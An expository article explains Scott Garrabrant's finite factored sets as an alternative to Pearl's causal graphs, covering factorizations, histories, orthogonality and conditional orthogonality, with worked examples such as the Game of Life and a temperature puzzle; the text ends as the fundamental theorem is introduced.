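# Finite factored sets: Scott Garrabrant's framework for time and causality

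## Causal graphs and the problem Garrabrant set out to solve

A finite factored set is a mathematical structure for inferring which variables depend on which, and in what order, from facts about statistical independence. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the idea in 2021. The structure represents the set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors, just as a plane is the product of an x-axis and a y-axis. It orders variables by the factors that determine their values. Garrabrant meant it as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of nodes and arrows that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for inferring causes from data. Most of its main concepts have counterparts in those graphs.

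### Independence

Probability theory starts from a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes. A random variable is in effect a question about the outcome, and its values are the possible answers. Two variables X and Y are independent when P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y) for every pair of values, so learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when, for each value of Z, the same equation holds among the outcomes with that value.

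Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 0.5. If the first toss comes up heads, that chance rises to 0.82, because the first result is evidence about which coin was drawn. The tosses are therefore dependent. But they are independent given the coin, because if an observer knows it is the heads-prone one, the second toss has a 0.9 chance of heads whatever happened on the first.

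Conditioning can also create a dependence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in separate rooms, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The two results are independent, but they become dependent given that the bell rings. Three equally likely outcomes then remain, and the first coin is heads in two of them, so its chance of heads is 2/3. Learning that the second coin landed tails raises that chance to 1, while learning that it landed heads lowers it to 1/2.

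### Graphs and d-separation

In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. It stresses that "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, since adding a variable may reveal that the influence passes through it. The arrows are causal in that they show what an intervention would change. On a gas grill, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. A cook who instead sets the flame with kerosene and a match changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because influence runs only in the direction of the arrows.

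The link between such a graph and statistics is the Markov condition. It holds when each variable, given its parents (the variables with arrows into it), is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. Equivalently, the joint distribution splits into one term per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition holds if each variable is a function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. Each error term stands for every influence on its variable from outside the graph.

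To find out which independences a given graph implies, one uses a rule called d-separation. It looks at the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and asks whether each path can carry a dependence. Three arrangements matter:

- In a chain, X → Y → Z, the path carries dependence until one conditions on Y.
- In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the same is true. The bent coin is a fork, with the choice of coin as Y and the two tosses as X and Z.
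- In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the path carries nothing until one conditions on Y or on something downstream of Y. The bell is a collider.

For longer paths, the rule combines these cases. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. The set d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them.

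Two papers from the late 1980s, which went online in 2013, established that d-separation is the right rule. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, showed that d-separation yields only valid independences. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, showed that for every graph, some probability distribution has exactly the independences the graph displays. Many people still find the rule hard to remember. Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) includes the remark that d-separation is the part of Pearl's theory nobody can remember, and *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) describes its conditions on paths as unintuitive.

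The Markov condition guarantees the independences that the graph implies, but it does not rule out extra ones. For example, a fertiliser might feed both a crop and the weeds that choke it. If the two effects cancel exactly, fertiliser and yield are independent even though fertiliser influences yield. The faithfulness condition excludes such cases by requiring that every independence in the distribution follow from the Markov condition. A graph that satisfies both conditions is a perfect map of the distribution, meaning that its d-separations correspond exactly to the distribution's independences.

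Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that, in linear models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never violate it. Exact cancellation is still possible, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies the observed independence over one that merely permits it. Garrabrant's framework relies on a similar assumption, which he calls general position.

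### How Pearl gets arrows out of statistics

In *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, the second chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2013) writes that philosophers since Hume have dreamed of learning causal relationships from raw data. He reverses the reasoning above, starting with a collection of variables and their joint distribution, and looks for the graphs that are perfect maps of that distribution.

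Suppose a statistician receives a very long table of records from the two coins and the bell, with the columns labelled only X, Y and Z. She finds that X and Y are dependent, whether or not she conditions on Z, and that Y and Z are dependent, whether or not she conditions on X. But X and Z are independent, and become dependent given Y.

If two variables in a graph have no arrow between them, some set of the other variables (possibly the empty set) d-separates them. Nothing separates X from Y, or Y from Z, so each of those pairs must be joined by an arrow. X and Z are independent, so there can be no arrow between them. The graph must therefore be X – Y – Z, and there are four ways to point its two arrows. Both chains and the fork would make X and Z dependent in general and independent given Y, which is the reverse of what she found, so only X → Y ← Z fits. She has concluded, without using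 a clock or touching either coin, that the two coins come before the bell.

The method doesn't always identify a single graph. If the table had come from the bent coin, either chain or the fork would have fitted equally well, and no amount of data could have decided among them. With only two variables, the method never finds a direction, because X → Y and Y → X imply the same independences. In general, it finds a class of graphs that imply the same independences, and for variables with finitely many values, narrowing this class requires assumptions about the functions involved. Such assumptions can achieve a lot for continuous variables. For example, assuming linear equations with independent errors that aren't normally distributed is enough to determine the direction between two variables. Hidden causes weaken the conclusion further. If there may be unrecorded variables, the statistician's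 findings also fit a graph in which X and Y share one hidden cause and Y and Z share another, so she can conclude only that Y causes neither X nor Z.

At Garrabrant's talk, Ramana Kumar doubted that a joint distribution could be enough to identify a causal graph, and asked whether Pearl also needed data from interventions. Andrew Critch replied that for some graphs the joint distribution alone identifies the graph with probability 1, under assumptions that fail only in cases of measure zero. The forum post *Why do minimal Bayes nets often correspond to causal models* accepts that a perfect map can fix the direction of many arrows, but asks what those arrows have to do with causation, in the sense of mechanisms that respond to intervention. The answer requires assumptions from outside the statistics. If the mechanisms have independent error terms and no influences cancel, then the true causal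 graph is one of the perfect maps. Someone who doubts either assumption can treat a perfect map only as a compact summary of the independences.

### The variables somebody has already chosen

Garrabrant admires this theory. In the talk he called it the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein, then said that Pearl was "kind of cheating". *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) explains the objection in full. People usually focus on the joint distribution, but the inference also depends heavily on the choice of "a collection of variables". Pearl's method starts from statistical data and a decision, made before the inference begins, about how to divide the world into variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may likewise reason correctly from the wrong variables.

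The literature on causal graphs already has examples of what goes wrong when variables are badly chosen. Suppose X, Y and Z are independent quantities, and only the sums U = X + Y and W = Y + Z are recorded. The sums are dependent because both contain Y, but neither causes the other, so a graph with just these two nodes and no arrow violates the Markov condition. Recording a variable too coarsely also causes problems. If a common cause varies continuously and the data record only whether it was high or low, its effects will usually stay correlated after one conditions on that record. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines therefore expect the Markov condition to hold for well-chosen variables. Garrabrant goes further and wants the reasoner to compare different ways of dividing a situation into variables and infer which is right.

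Garrabrant suggests starting without a list of variables. He takes only a finite sample space and a probability distribution on it, then allows every variable that could be defined on that space. Each variable corresponds to a partition, which divides the sample space into non-overlapping parts, one for each value. The two fair coins have four joint outcomes, which can be partitioned in fifteen ways. Three of these partitions correspond to the questions "Did the first coin land heads?", "Did the bell ring?" and "What was the full result?" Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 outcomes, and the number of ways to partition them has well over a thousand digits.

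Pearl's method fails here because many of these variables are functions of one another, not because there are so many of them. The full result of the two tosses determines whether the bell rang, so given that result, the bell is trivially independent of everything. These independences come from how the variables are defined and are not evidence of influence or its absence, but the method cannot set them aside, and some collections of variables related in this way have no perfect map. Garrabrant limits this criticism to the early chapters of *Causality* and to cases without data from interventions. Within those limits, he concludes that the graphs must be replaced. His framework still takes the sample space as given, so someone must decide which differences between outcomes to record.

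### Agents inside their world

Garrabrant was working towards AI alignment rather than causal inference. He said in his talk that his main motivation was to reduce existential risk, which for him meant finding out how to align advanced AI, and that his strategy was to develop a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimising. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in June 2021 for *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, proposed a definition that Garrabrant accepted: embedded agency is the study of agents whose thinking is part of the physical world, where other things can model and modify it.

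Graphs have trouble here for the same reason as before. A Go player may predict what will follow from a move and then make the move because of that prediction. The prediction influences the move, which influences the outcome. But an accurate prediction is also a rough copy of the outcome, which suggests an arrow from the outcome back to the prediction. The graph then contains a loop, which the theory forbids. Garrabrant suspected that such loops come from confusing a variable with a less detailed version of itself, and that a framework that could represent both versions might avoid them. He had already studied the boundary between agent and world with an earlier model, Cartesian frames. He told Filan that he sometimes thought this line of work wouldn't prove useful and that he should do something else.

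Disagreement about the framework has centred on four questions. The first is what "before" means in it. A commenter on the talk, cousin_it, objected that Garrabrant's relation seems less about causality than about what "depends on fewer basic facts", and Garrabrant replied that this was partly why he spoke of time and not of causality. The second is what the framework adds to graphs. Garrabrant claims to infer an order from two variables, where Pearl's method finds none, but he grants that Pearl's extra assumptions sometimes allow conclusions that his own approach can't reach. The third is whether the framework helps to describe agents inside their world. Garrabrant developed it for this purpose, but in 2021 this was still a hope. The fourth is whether it can be used on data. Garrabrant says the inference makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat an enormous number of times, and his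 list of future work included whether a computer could carry it out, how efficiently, and what happens when the sets are infinite.

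## Factorizations, histories and the definition of "before"

If every partition of a set counts as a variable, most variables are functions of others, so the basic ones have to be specified. Garrabrant's framework specifies them with a factorization. It then defines history, orthogonality and "before" in terms of which basic variables are needed to determine which others, without using probability.

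### Partitions

A partition divides a set S into non-empty, non-overlapping parts, one for each answer to a question about its elements. A trivial partition has a single part, so the answer is the same for every element. The discrete partition puts each element in its own part and corresponds to the question "Which element is it?"

Partition X is finer than Y, and Y is coarser than X, if any two elements in the same part of X are also in the same part of Y. The value of X then determines the value of Y. Garrabrant writes "X is finer than Y" as X ≥ Y, against the usual convention, because he thinks of a partition as an ability to tell elements apart, and a finer partition separates more of them.

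The common refinement of partitions X and Y is the coarsest partition that separates any two elements separated by X or Y. On the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, for example, one partition separates the small numbers {0, 1} from the large ones {2, 3}, and another separates the even numbers {0, 2} from the odd ones {1, 3}. Their common refinement is the discrete partition, because only 1 is both small and odd, and each of the other three combinations also fits exactly one number.

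### Factorizations

A factorization of S is a set B of nontrivial partitions of S, called factors, such that for every way of choosing one part from each factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. For example, the partitions small/large and even/odd form a factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}. A finite factored set, written (S, B), is a finite set S together with a factorization B of S. The researcher John Wentworth, commenting during a second talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, pictured it as a set with a coordinate system attached. Each factor is a coordinate, and each element has a unique list of coordinate values.

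A set of partitions is not a factorization if some choice of one part from each has more than one element in common, or none. A commenter on the first talk, lemonhope, asked whether it would be enough for the intersections of chosen parts to cover S between them. Garrabrant replied that a five-element set would then have a factorization consisting of {{0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}} and {{0, 2, 4}, {1, 3}}. The intersections do cover the set, but 2 and 4 are in the same part of both partitions. The opposite failure occurs if the partitions of {0, 1, 2, 3} into small/large and even/odd are joined by a third, which separates the inner numbers {1, 2} from the outer ones {0, 3}, because no number is small, even and inner.

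Garrabrant stresses that factorizations and partitions are dual to each other, which shows when the two definitions stand side by side:

- A partition of S is a set of non-empty subsets of S such that the obvious function from their disjoint union to S is a bijection (it matches the members of the two sets one to one, with none left over).
- A factorization of S is a set of nontrivial partitions of S such that the obvious function from S to their product is a bijection.

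In the definition of a partition, the function sends each member of each subset to itself. In the definition of a factorization, it sends each element of S to the list of parts that contain it. The second definition comes from the first by replacing subsets with partitions, "non-empty" with "nontrivial" and the disjoint union with the product, then reversing the direction of the function. A factorization therefore presents S as a product rather than as a sum of pieces.

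### Counting them

It follows from the bijection that the size of S is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors. All the parts of one factor must also be the same size, because each contains one element for every combination of values of the other factors. These two facts are enough to find every factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}. The discrete partition is a factorization by itself. Otherwise, since the only other way to write 4 as a product is 2 × 2, there must be two factors, each splitting the set into two pairs. Three partitions do that, and any two of them work together, which gives four factorizations in all:

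- the discrete partition alone: {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}}
- small/large and even/odd: {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}
- small/large and inner/outer: {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}
- even/odd and inner/outer: {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} and {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}

A set whose size is a prime number p has only one factorization. The number of parts in each factor must divide p and can't be 1, because factors are nontrivial, so it is p. Only the discrete partition has p parts. The framework can still describe a situation with seven possible outcomes in terms of several factors, because Garrabrant lets us model the outcomes an observer can distinguish using a larger factored set with some hidden structure.

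For sizes that aren't prime, the number of factorizations grows quickly. A six-element set has 61, an eight-element set has 1,681 and a twelve-element set has 13,638,241. To count them, one can arrange the elements in a grid. Six elements fill a grid of two rows and three columns in 720 ways, but reordering the rows (2 ways) or the columns (6 ways) doesn't change which elements share a row or a column. That leaves 720 / 12 = 60 factorizations, and the discrete partition makes 61. For eight elements, the 4 × 2 grids give 840 and the 2 × 2 × 2 grids give another 840. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the general formula, which follows the same reasoning and sums over all the ways to write n as a product.

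Counting the factorizations of a set with n elements, for each n, gives a sequence of integers. Garrabrant was surprised to find it missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database mathematicians use to check whether a sequence is already known, even after he adjusted the degenerate cases. He regarded it as the multiplicative counterpart of the Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set and are number 110 among the more than 300,000 sequences in the OEIS. He added his sequence on 30 April 2021 as A338681.

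Group theorists had already defined factorizations, although Garrabrant said in the talk that they didn't seem to have been studied before. Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider, in *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups*, call a set of partitions a Cartesian decomposition if any parts chosen one from each partition have exactly one element in common. This is Garrabrant's condition in almost the same words. *Intransitive Cartesian decompositions preserved by innately transitive permutation groups* credits the concept to L. Kovács. These mathematicians wanted to know which groups of symmetries preserve such a decomposition. Garrabrant's own contribution begins with using such decompositions to define independence and order.

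### Histories

The values of all the factors together pick out a single element of S, so they determine every variable on S. Most variables that matter in practice depend on only some of the factors. The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X.

"Smallest" here means that the history is contained in every other set of factors that determines X. It isn't obvious that such a set exists. At the second talk, Jason Gross asked why there couldn't be two minimal sets, neither containing the other. For an arbitrary collection of variables, there could be. Given small/large, even/odd and inner/outer, one can find out whether a number is small by asking directly or by asking the other two questions. For example, a number that is even and outer must be 0, which is small. The sets {small/large} and {even/odd, inner/outer} both determine the answer,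 and neither contains the other because they share no members.

In a factorization this can't happen, and the proof uses what Garrabrant calls a chimera function. Given two elements s and t and a set C of factors, the chimera χ_C(s, t) is the element that has the same values as s on the factors in C and as t on all the others. There is exactly one such element, by the definition of a factorization. For example, if the factors are small/large and even/odd, the chimera that is small like 0 and odd like 3 is 1.

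A set C determines X exactly when χ_C(s, t) always lies in the same part of X as s. In other words, the values of the remaining factors can come from any element t without making a difference. Now suppose that C and D both determine X. Then:

1. χ_D(s, t) lies in the same part of X as s, because D determines X.
2. χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t) lies in the same part of X as χ_D(s, t), because C determines X, so it too lies in the same part as s.
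3. This second chimera has the value of s on the factors that belong to both C and D, and the value of t on all the others. It is therefore χ_{C∩D}(s, t).

So the factors common to C and D are enough to determine X. The history of X is the set of factors common to every subset of B that determines X. B itself always determines X and has only finitely many subsets, so repeating the intersection shows that the history also determines X. This argument works only for finitely many intersections, which is one reason Garrabrant restricts the theory to finite sets.

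The history of a factor contains only that factor, and only a constant (the trivial partition) has an empty history. If X is coarser than Y, then h(X) is contained in h(Y). The history of the common refinement of X and Y is the union of their histories.

### Orthogonality and "before"

Garrabrant defines both relations by comparing histories:

- X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
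- X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y).
- X is strictly before Y if h(X) is a proper subset of h(Y), so that Y's history also contains something else.

For example, let S be the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The factors are X and Y. Then h(X) = {X} and h(Y) = {Y}, while h(V) = {X, Y}, because neither bit alone determines whether the two are equal. X and Y are orthogonal, and neither is before the other. Both are strictly before V, and V is not orthogonal to either.

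The set of four strings has fifteen partitions. With these factors, the constant has an empty history, X and Y each have a history of one factor, and the other twelve partitions all have the history {X, Y}. One of the twelve is the bell from the earlier example with two coins, which corresponds to the question "Is at least one bit 1?" The bell and V are different variables with the same history, so each is before the other, but neither is strictly before the other.

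These answers depend on the choice of factorization, and each of the four factorizations listed above gives a different one. The four strings, read as binary numbers, are 0, 1, 2 and 3. X then separates small from large, Y separates even from odd, and V separates outer from inner. In the table, D stands for the discrete partition.

| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
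| X, Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y strictly before V |
| X, V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V strictly before Y |
| Y, V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V strictly before X |
| D | {D} | {D} | {D} | each before the others, none strictly |

The first three rows differ only in the names of the variables. Nothing in the set of four strings makes the XOR, V, less basic than the bits, since the second bit is also the XOR of the first bit and V. Preferring one row to another requires further information, which Garrabrant gets from statistical independence.

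### The Game of Life

Garrabrant's main illustration is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The initial board therefore determines every later board.

He takes S to be the set of all possible runs from a square board whose rows and columns are numbered from −n to n. At each step he drops the outermost ring of cells, because their states depend on cells outside the board. Each run corresponds to one initial board, so S has 2^((2n+1)²) elements. It has an obvious factorization, with one factor for each initial cell, namely whether that cell was alive at time 0.

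Every later cell is a variable too. The state of a cell at time 1 depends on a 3 × 3 square of initial cells, and at time 2 on a 5 × 5 square. In general, the history of the cell in row r and column c at time t is the square of initial cells at most t rows and t columns away. A factor that never affects the outcome doesn't belong to the history, even if it appears in the calculation, so one has to check that each of those cells can make a difference. Garrabrant said in *Finite Factored Sets* that he had built small patterns in the game to confirm this.

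One cell is strictly before another if its square is smaller and lies inside the other's. This happens exactly when its time is earlier and neither the row distance nor the column distance between the cells exceeds the difference between their times. Two cells are orthogonal if their squares don't overlap, which happens exactly when the row distance or the column distance is greater than the sum of their times.

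Suppose n = 4, so the initial board has 81 cells. Cell A is in row 0, column 0 at time 1. Cell B is in row 1, column 0 at time 2. Cell C is in row 0, column 3 at time 1.

- The square for A lies inside the square for B, so A is strictly before B.
- The squares for A and C lie side by side and share no initial cell, so A and C are orthogonal.
- The squares for B and C share three initial cells, so B and C are not orthogonal, although they would become so if one conditioned on those three cells.

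C occurs at an earlier time than B but isn't before it, because some of the initial cells that affect C are too far away to affect B. Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of relativity, which contain everything that could have influenced an event. One event can influence another only if the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's.

The order matches the game's own clock for single cells but not for the whole visible board. The board's state at any time t has all the initial cells in its history, so the board at time 1 and the board at time 3 are each before the other. The match also depends on choosing the initial cells as factors. The commenter cousin_it asked whether some other factorization might put a later step before an earlier one. Garrabrant agreed that a large run has an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with its own "before". Whether the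 relation should be called time became a matter of dispute.

### "Before" without factors

"Before" can also be defined without mentioning factors or histories. Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

If h(X) is a subset of h(Y), then any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X). Conversely, suppose h(X) is not a subset of h(Y). Then some factor b belongs to h(X) but not to h(Y). Since b is itself a variable with history {b}, it is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

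For example, if the factors are the two bits X and Y, then Y is orthogonal to X but not to the XOR, so the XOR is not before X. Only the constant variable is orthogonal to the XOR, and it is orthogonal to everything, so every variable on the four strings is before the XOR.

A single comparison is enough to test whether X is before Y. The finest variable orthogonal to Y is the common refinement of all the factors outside h(Y), and X is before Y exactly when X is orthogonal to this variable. For cell B in the Game of Life, this variable records the state of every initial cell outside B's 5 × 5 square. Another cell is before B if its state doesn't depend on any of those initial cells.

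In the comments on his talk, Garrabrant explained that if Z is orthogonal to Y, then Z is useless for learning about Y. Combining several such variables doesn't help, because if each of their histories is disjoint from h(Y), so is the union. "X is before Y" then means that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. Garrabrant thought of time in roughly this way before he had the theory, and he holds that the idea doesn't depend on factored sets. Within the theory, this definition implies that anyone who knew which variables were orthogonal could recover the whole temporal order without knowing the factors.

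## Conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

The definition of orthogonality so far assumes that nothing is known about the outcome. Pearl's method also relies on conditional independence, so Garrabrant needs a version for when part of the outcome is known.

Sometimes we can condition a history by deleting the known factors. Cells B and C in the Game of Life become orthogonal once we know the three initial cells they share, because those cells drop out of both histories. But learning something can also create a dependence, as the ringing bell did between two coins. A simpler case is a report that the two coins match, after which either result determines the other. Their histories shared no factor before the report and must share one after it, so at least one history has to grow, which can't happen by deleting factors.

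### Histories within an event

An event E is a subset of S, such as the set of outcomes in which the coins match. The conditional history of X given E, written h(X|E), is the smallest set C of factors that meets two requirements:

1. C determines X within E. If two elements of E have the same values on the factors in C, they lie in the same part of X.
2. E splits into a product across C and the remaining factors. If s and t are in E, then the chimera χ_C(s, t), which has the values of s on C and the values of t on all other factors, is also in E.

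The second requirement involves only C and E. It means that an element is in E whenever its values on the factors in C and its values on the other factors are each compatible with E when checked separately. As Garrabrant puts it, conditioning on E doesn't entangle any factor in C with a factor outside C. If E is the whole of S, the requirement always holds, and the definition reduces to the ordinary history.

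The matching coins show why the first requirement isn't enough. Let the factors be the first bit X and the second bit Y, and let E be {00, 11}. There are four sets of factors to consider as the history of X given E:

| C | Does C determine X within E? | Does E split across C and the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| { } | no | yes |
| {X} | yes | no |
| {Y} | yes | no |
| {X, Y} | yes | yes |

With only the first requirement, {X} and {Y} would both qualify, and because they have no factor in common, there would be no smallest set. If we simply assigned each bit its own factor as its history, the two bits would count as orthogonal given that they match, even though each would then determine the other. The second requirement rules out {X}, because taking the first bit from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, which isn't a match. It rules out {Y} for the same reason. That leaves {X, Y}, which is also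 the history of Y given E, so the two conditional histories overlap and the bits are not orthogonal given E.

The second requirement also repairs the proof that a smallest set exists. One step of that proof uses the fact that C determines X for a chimera χ_D(s, t). Within an event E, C is only guaranteed to determine X for elements of E, so this step fails if the chimera lies outside E. The second requirement ensures that the chimera is in E.

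If E splits across a set of factors, it also splits across the set's complement, and if it splits across two sets, it also splits across their intersection. The smallest non-empty sets across which E splits therefore partition the factors into blocks. Within E, factors constrain others in their own block but not those in other blocks. The conditional history of X given E consists of the whole blocks that make a difference to X within E. For ordinary histories, a set that determines X still meets the requirement after a factor is added, but here adding one member of a block without the others breaks the second requirement.

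In July 2021, Daniel Filan posted two worked examples of these definitions on LessWrong. The first has four factors, x₁ to x₄, each a number from −2 to 2 with two decimal places, and the event is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The first three numbers can be pictured as a position in a room, the fourth as a time, and the event as the position lying on a metal sheet that leans across a corner. The set {x₁} determines x₁, but it isn't the history of x₁ given the event, because taking x₁ from one point in the event and the other values from another can give a point outside it. For example, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7) are both in the event, but combining them this way gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7), whose first three numbers add up to 1.3. The set {x₁, x₂} also fails, because x₃ can still come from a different point. The blocks are therefore {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄}. Given the event, x₁ and x₂ both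 have the history {x₁, x₂, x₃}, so they aren't orthogonal, but both are still orthogonal to x₄.

### Conditioning on a variable

X and Y are orthogonal given the event E if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share no factors. They are orthogonal given a variable Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if they are orthogonal given every part z of Z. X has a separate history for each part of Z, and these can differ, so the framework does not define a single history of X given Z.

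Suppose a bell rings if at least one of two coins, X and Y, lands heads, and let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. If the bell is silent, the outcome is 00. Every variable is then constant, so every history is empty and the coins are orthogonal. If the bell rings, the outcome is 01, 10 or 11. Taking the first bit from 01 and the second from 10 gives 00, so this event doesn't split, and both coins have the history {X, Y}. The coins are therefore not orthogonal given the bell, since that would require them to be orthogonal in both cases.

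In Filan's second example, conditioning turns a dependence into orthogonality. Bob and Charlie each measure Alice's height with an imperfect instrument. The factors are her height, Bob's error and Charlie's error. The measurements can't be factors alongside her height, because factors have to be independent and both measurements depend on her height. Bob's measurement has the history {height, Bob's error} and Charlie's has {height, Charlie's error}, so the two aren't orthogonal. Suppose we condition on the event that Alice is two metres tall. This event restricts only one factor, so each factor is a block by itself, and within the event Bob's measurement depends only on Bob's error and Charlie's only on Charlie's error. The same holds for any other height, so the measurements are orthogonal given her height. The same definition of conditional orthogonality covers this example, which would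 be a fork in a causal graph, and the bell example, which would be a collider.

In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant claimed that conditional orthogonality has a much simpler and nicer definition than d-separation. He declined to give an intuition for the definition's second requirement and asked the audience to judge it by its consequences. The definition is shorter, with no paths to trace and no special clause for a collider's descendants. Applying it can take more work, because one has to find the blocks again for every value of Z.

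### Five axioms, and one that fails

Among the consequences Garrabrant had in mind are five rules for deriving one conditional orthogonality from others. Write Y ∨ W for the common refinement of Y and W, which is the variable one knows when one knows both. For any partitions X, Y, Z and W of a finite factored set:

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
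- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. If two variables together are irrelevant to X, each alone is too.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W). If two variables together are irrelevant to X, learning one of them doesn't make the other relevant.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once Y is known, then the two together are irrelevant.
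- Composition: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If each of two variables is irrelevant, so are both together.

The first four are the semigraphoid axioms, and a relation that also satisfies the fifth is a compositional semigraphoid. The axioms are usually stated for disjoint sets of variables and their unions. Garrabrant's version replaces the sets with partitions and the unions with common refinements, and it does not require disjointness.

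Decomposition and composition follow from the fact that, within any event, the history of Y ∨ W is the union of the histories of Y and W. Weak union is harder. A commenter on the talk, FjolleJagt, had hoped to prove it by showing that a history can never grow when one conditions on something further. The matching coins rule that out, since the history of the first bit grows from {X} to {X, Y} when we learn that the bits match. Garrabrant replied with two lemmas:

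1. If h(X|E) and h(Y|E) have no factor in common, then learning the value of Y within E leaves the history of X unchanged.
2. The history of X ∨ Y given E consists of h(X|E) together with the histories of Y given each value of X within E.

The first lemma holds because E splits into a condition on the factors in the history of X and a condition on the remaining factors, and learning Y restricts only the remaining factors. For weak union, suppose that X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z. Within any part z of Z, the histories of X and W are disjoint, so by the first lemma the history of X stays the same when we learn W. By the second lemma, the history of Y after we learn W lies inside the history of Y ∨ W given z, which is disjoint from that of X. So X is orthogonal to Y given Z ∨ W. Contraction follows from the same two lemmas.

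Garrabrant remarked that the lemmas look suspiciously like facts about entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of two variables together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy remaining in the second once the first is known, and learning an independent variable doesn't change a variable's entropy. Histories behave the same way, with sets of factors in place of numbers and union in place of addition.

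Ordinary probabilistic independence satisfies the four semigraphoid axioms but not always composition. If V is the XOR of two fair coin tosses, the first coin is independent of the second and also of V, because V is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first coin shows. But the second coin and V together determine the first, so no factored set has orthogonalities that exactly match these independences. Garrabrant excludes this case by assuming general position, since the first coin and V are no longer independent if the second coin is even slightly biased. He also suggested in the comments that one could add symmetries to the framework as a second source of independence alongside orthogonality, though the theorem below would then no longer account for every independence.

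Conditional orthogonality does not satisfy a further axiom, intersection, which d-separation does:

If X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W) and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z.

Suppose a shop records its daily ice-cream sales and the day's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Given the Fahrenheit figure, the Celsius figure is irrelevant to sales because it is already known, and vice versa. By intersection, with Z trivial, the two figures together would be irrelevant to sales, even if people buy more ice cream on hot days.

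In a factored set, the two temperature columns are the same partition, because they separate the same outcomes. Garrabrant proves that X ⊥ X | Y holds exactly when Y is at least as fine as X. A variable is orthogonal to itself given anything that determines it, because it is then constant and its history is empty. In particular, X ⊥ X | X is always true. If we put X in place of both Y and W in the intersection axiom, both premises hold, and the conclusion is X ⊥ X, which is true only of constants. So if every partition counts as a variable, the intersection axiom fails unless all variables are constant.

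Garrabrant therefore told his audience that intersection is an axiom "you shouldn't have even wanted in the first place". He said it doesn't work well with determinism, where variables are functions of one another. Intersection does hold for any probability distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability, but perfect copies always make some combinations impossible. Because d-separation obeys intersection, no causal graph with separate nodes for sales, Celsius and Fahrenheit is a perfect map of the shop's records.

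There is also a philosophical disagreement. A graph with two temperature nodes has to show which one sales respond to. In his interview with Filan, Garrabrant denied that this question makes sense for two copies, because he holds that nothing about a variable is real beyond its information content. A defender of graphs might answer that two thermometers that have always agreed are still two things, and that somebody could tamper with one. But if tampering is a real possibility, the sample space should include outcomes in which the thermometers disagree, and on that larger space they are no longer copies.

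### The theorem

Nothing so far has required probabilities. To introduce them, Garrabrant defines a probability distribution on a factored set (S, B) as a distribution P on S under which the factors are independent. The probability of each element is then the product of the probabilities of its factor values:

P({s}) = the product, over all factors b in B, of P([s]_b)

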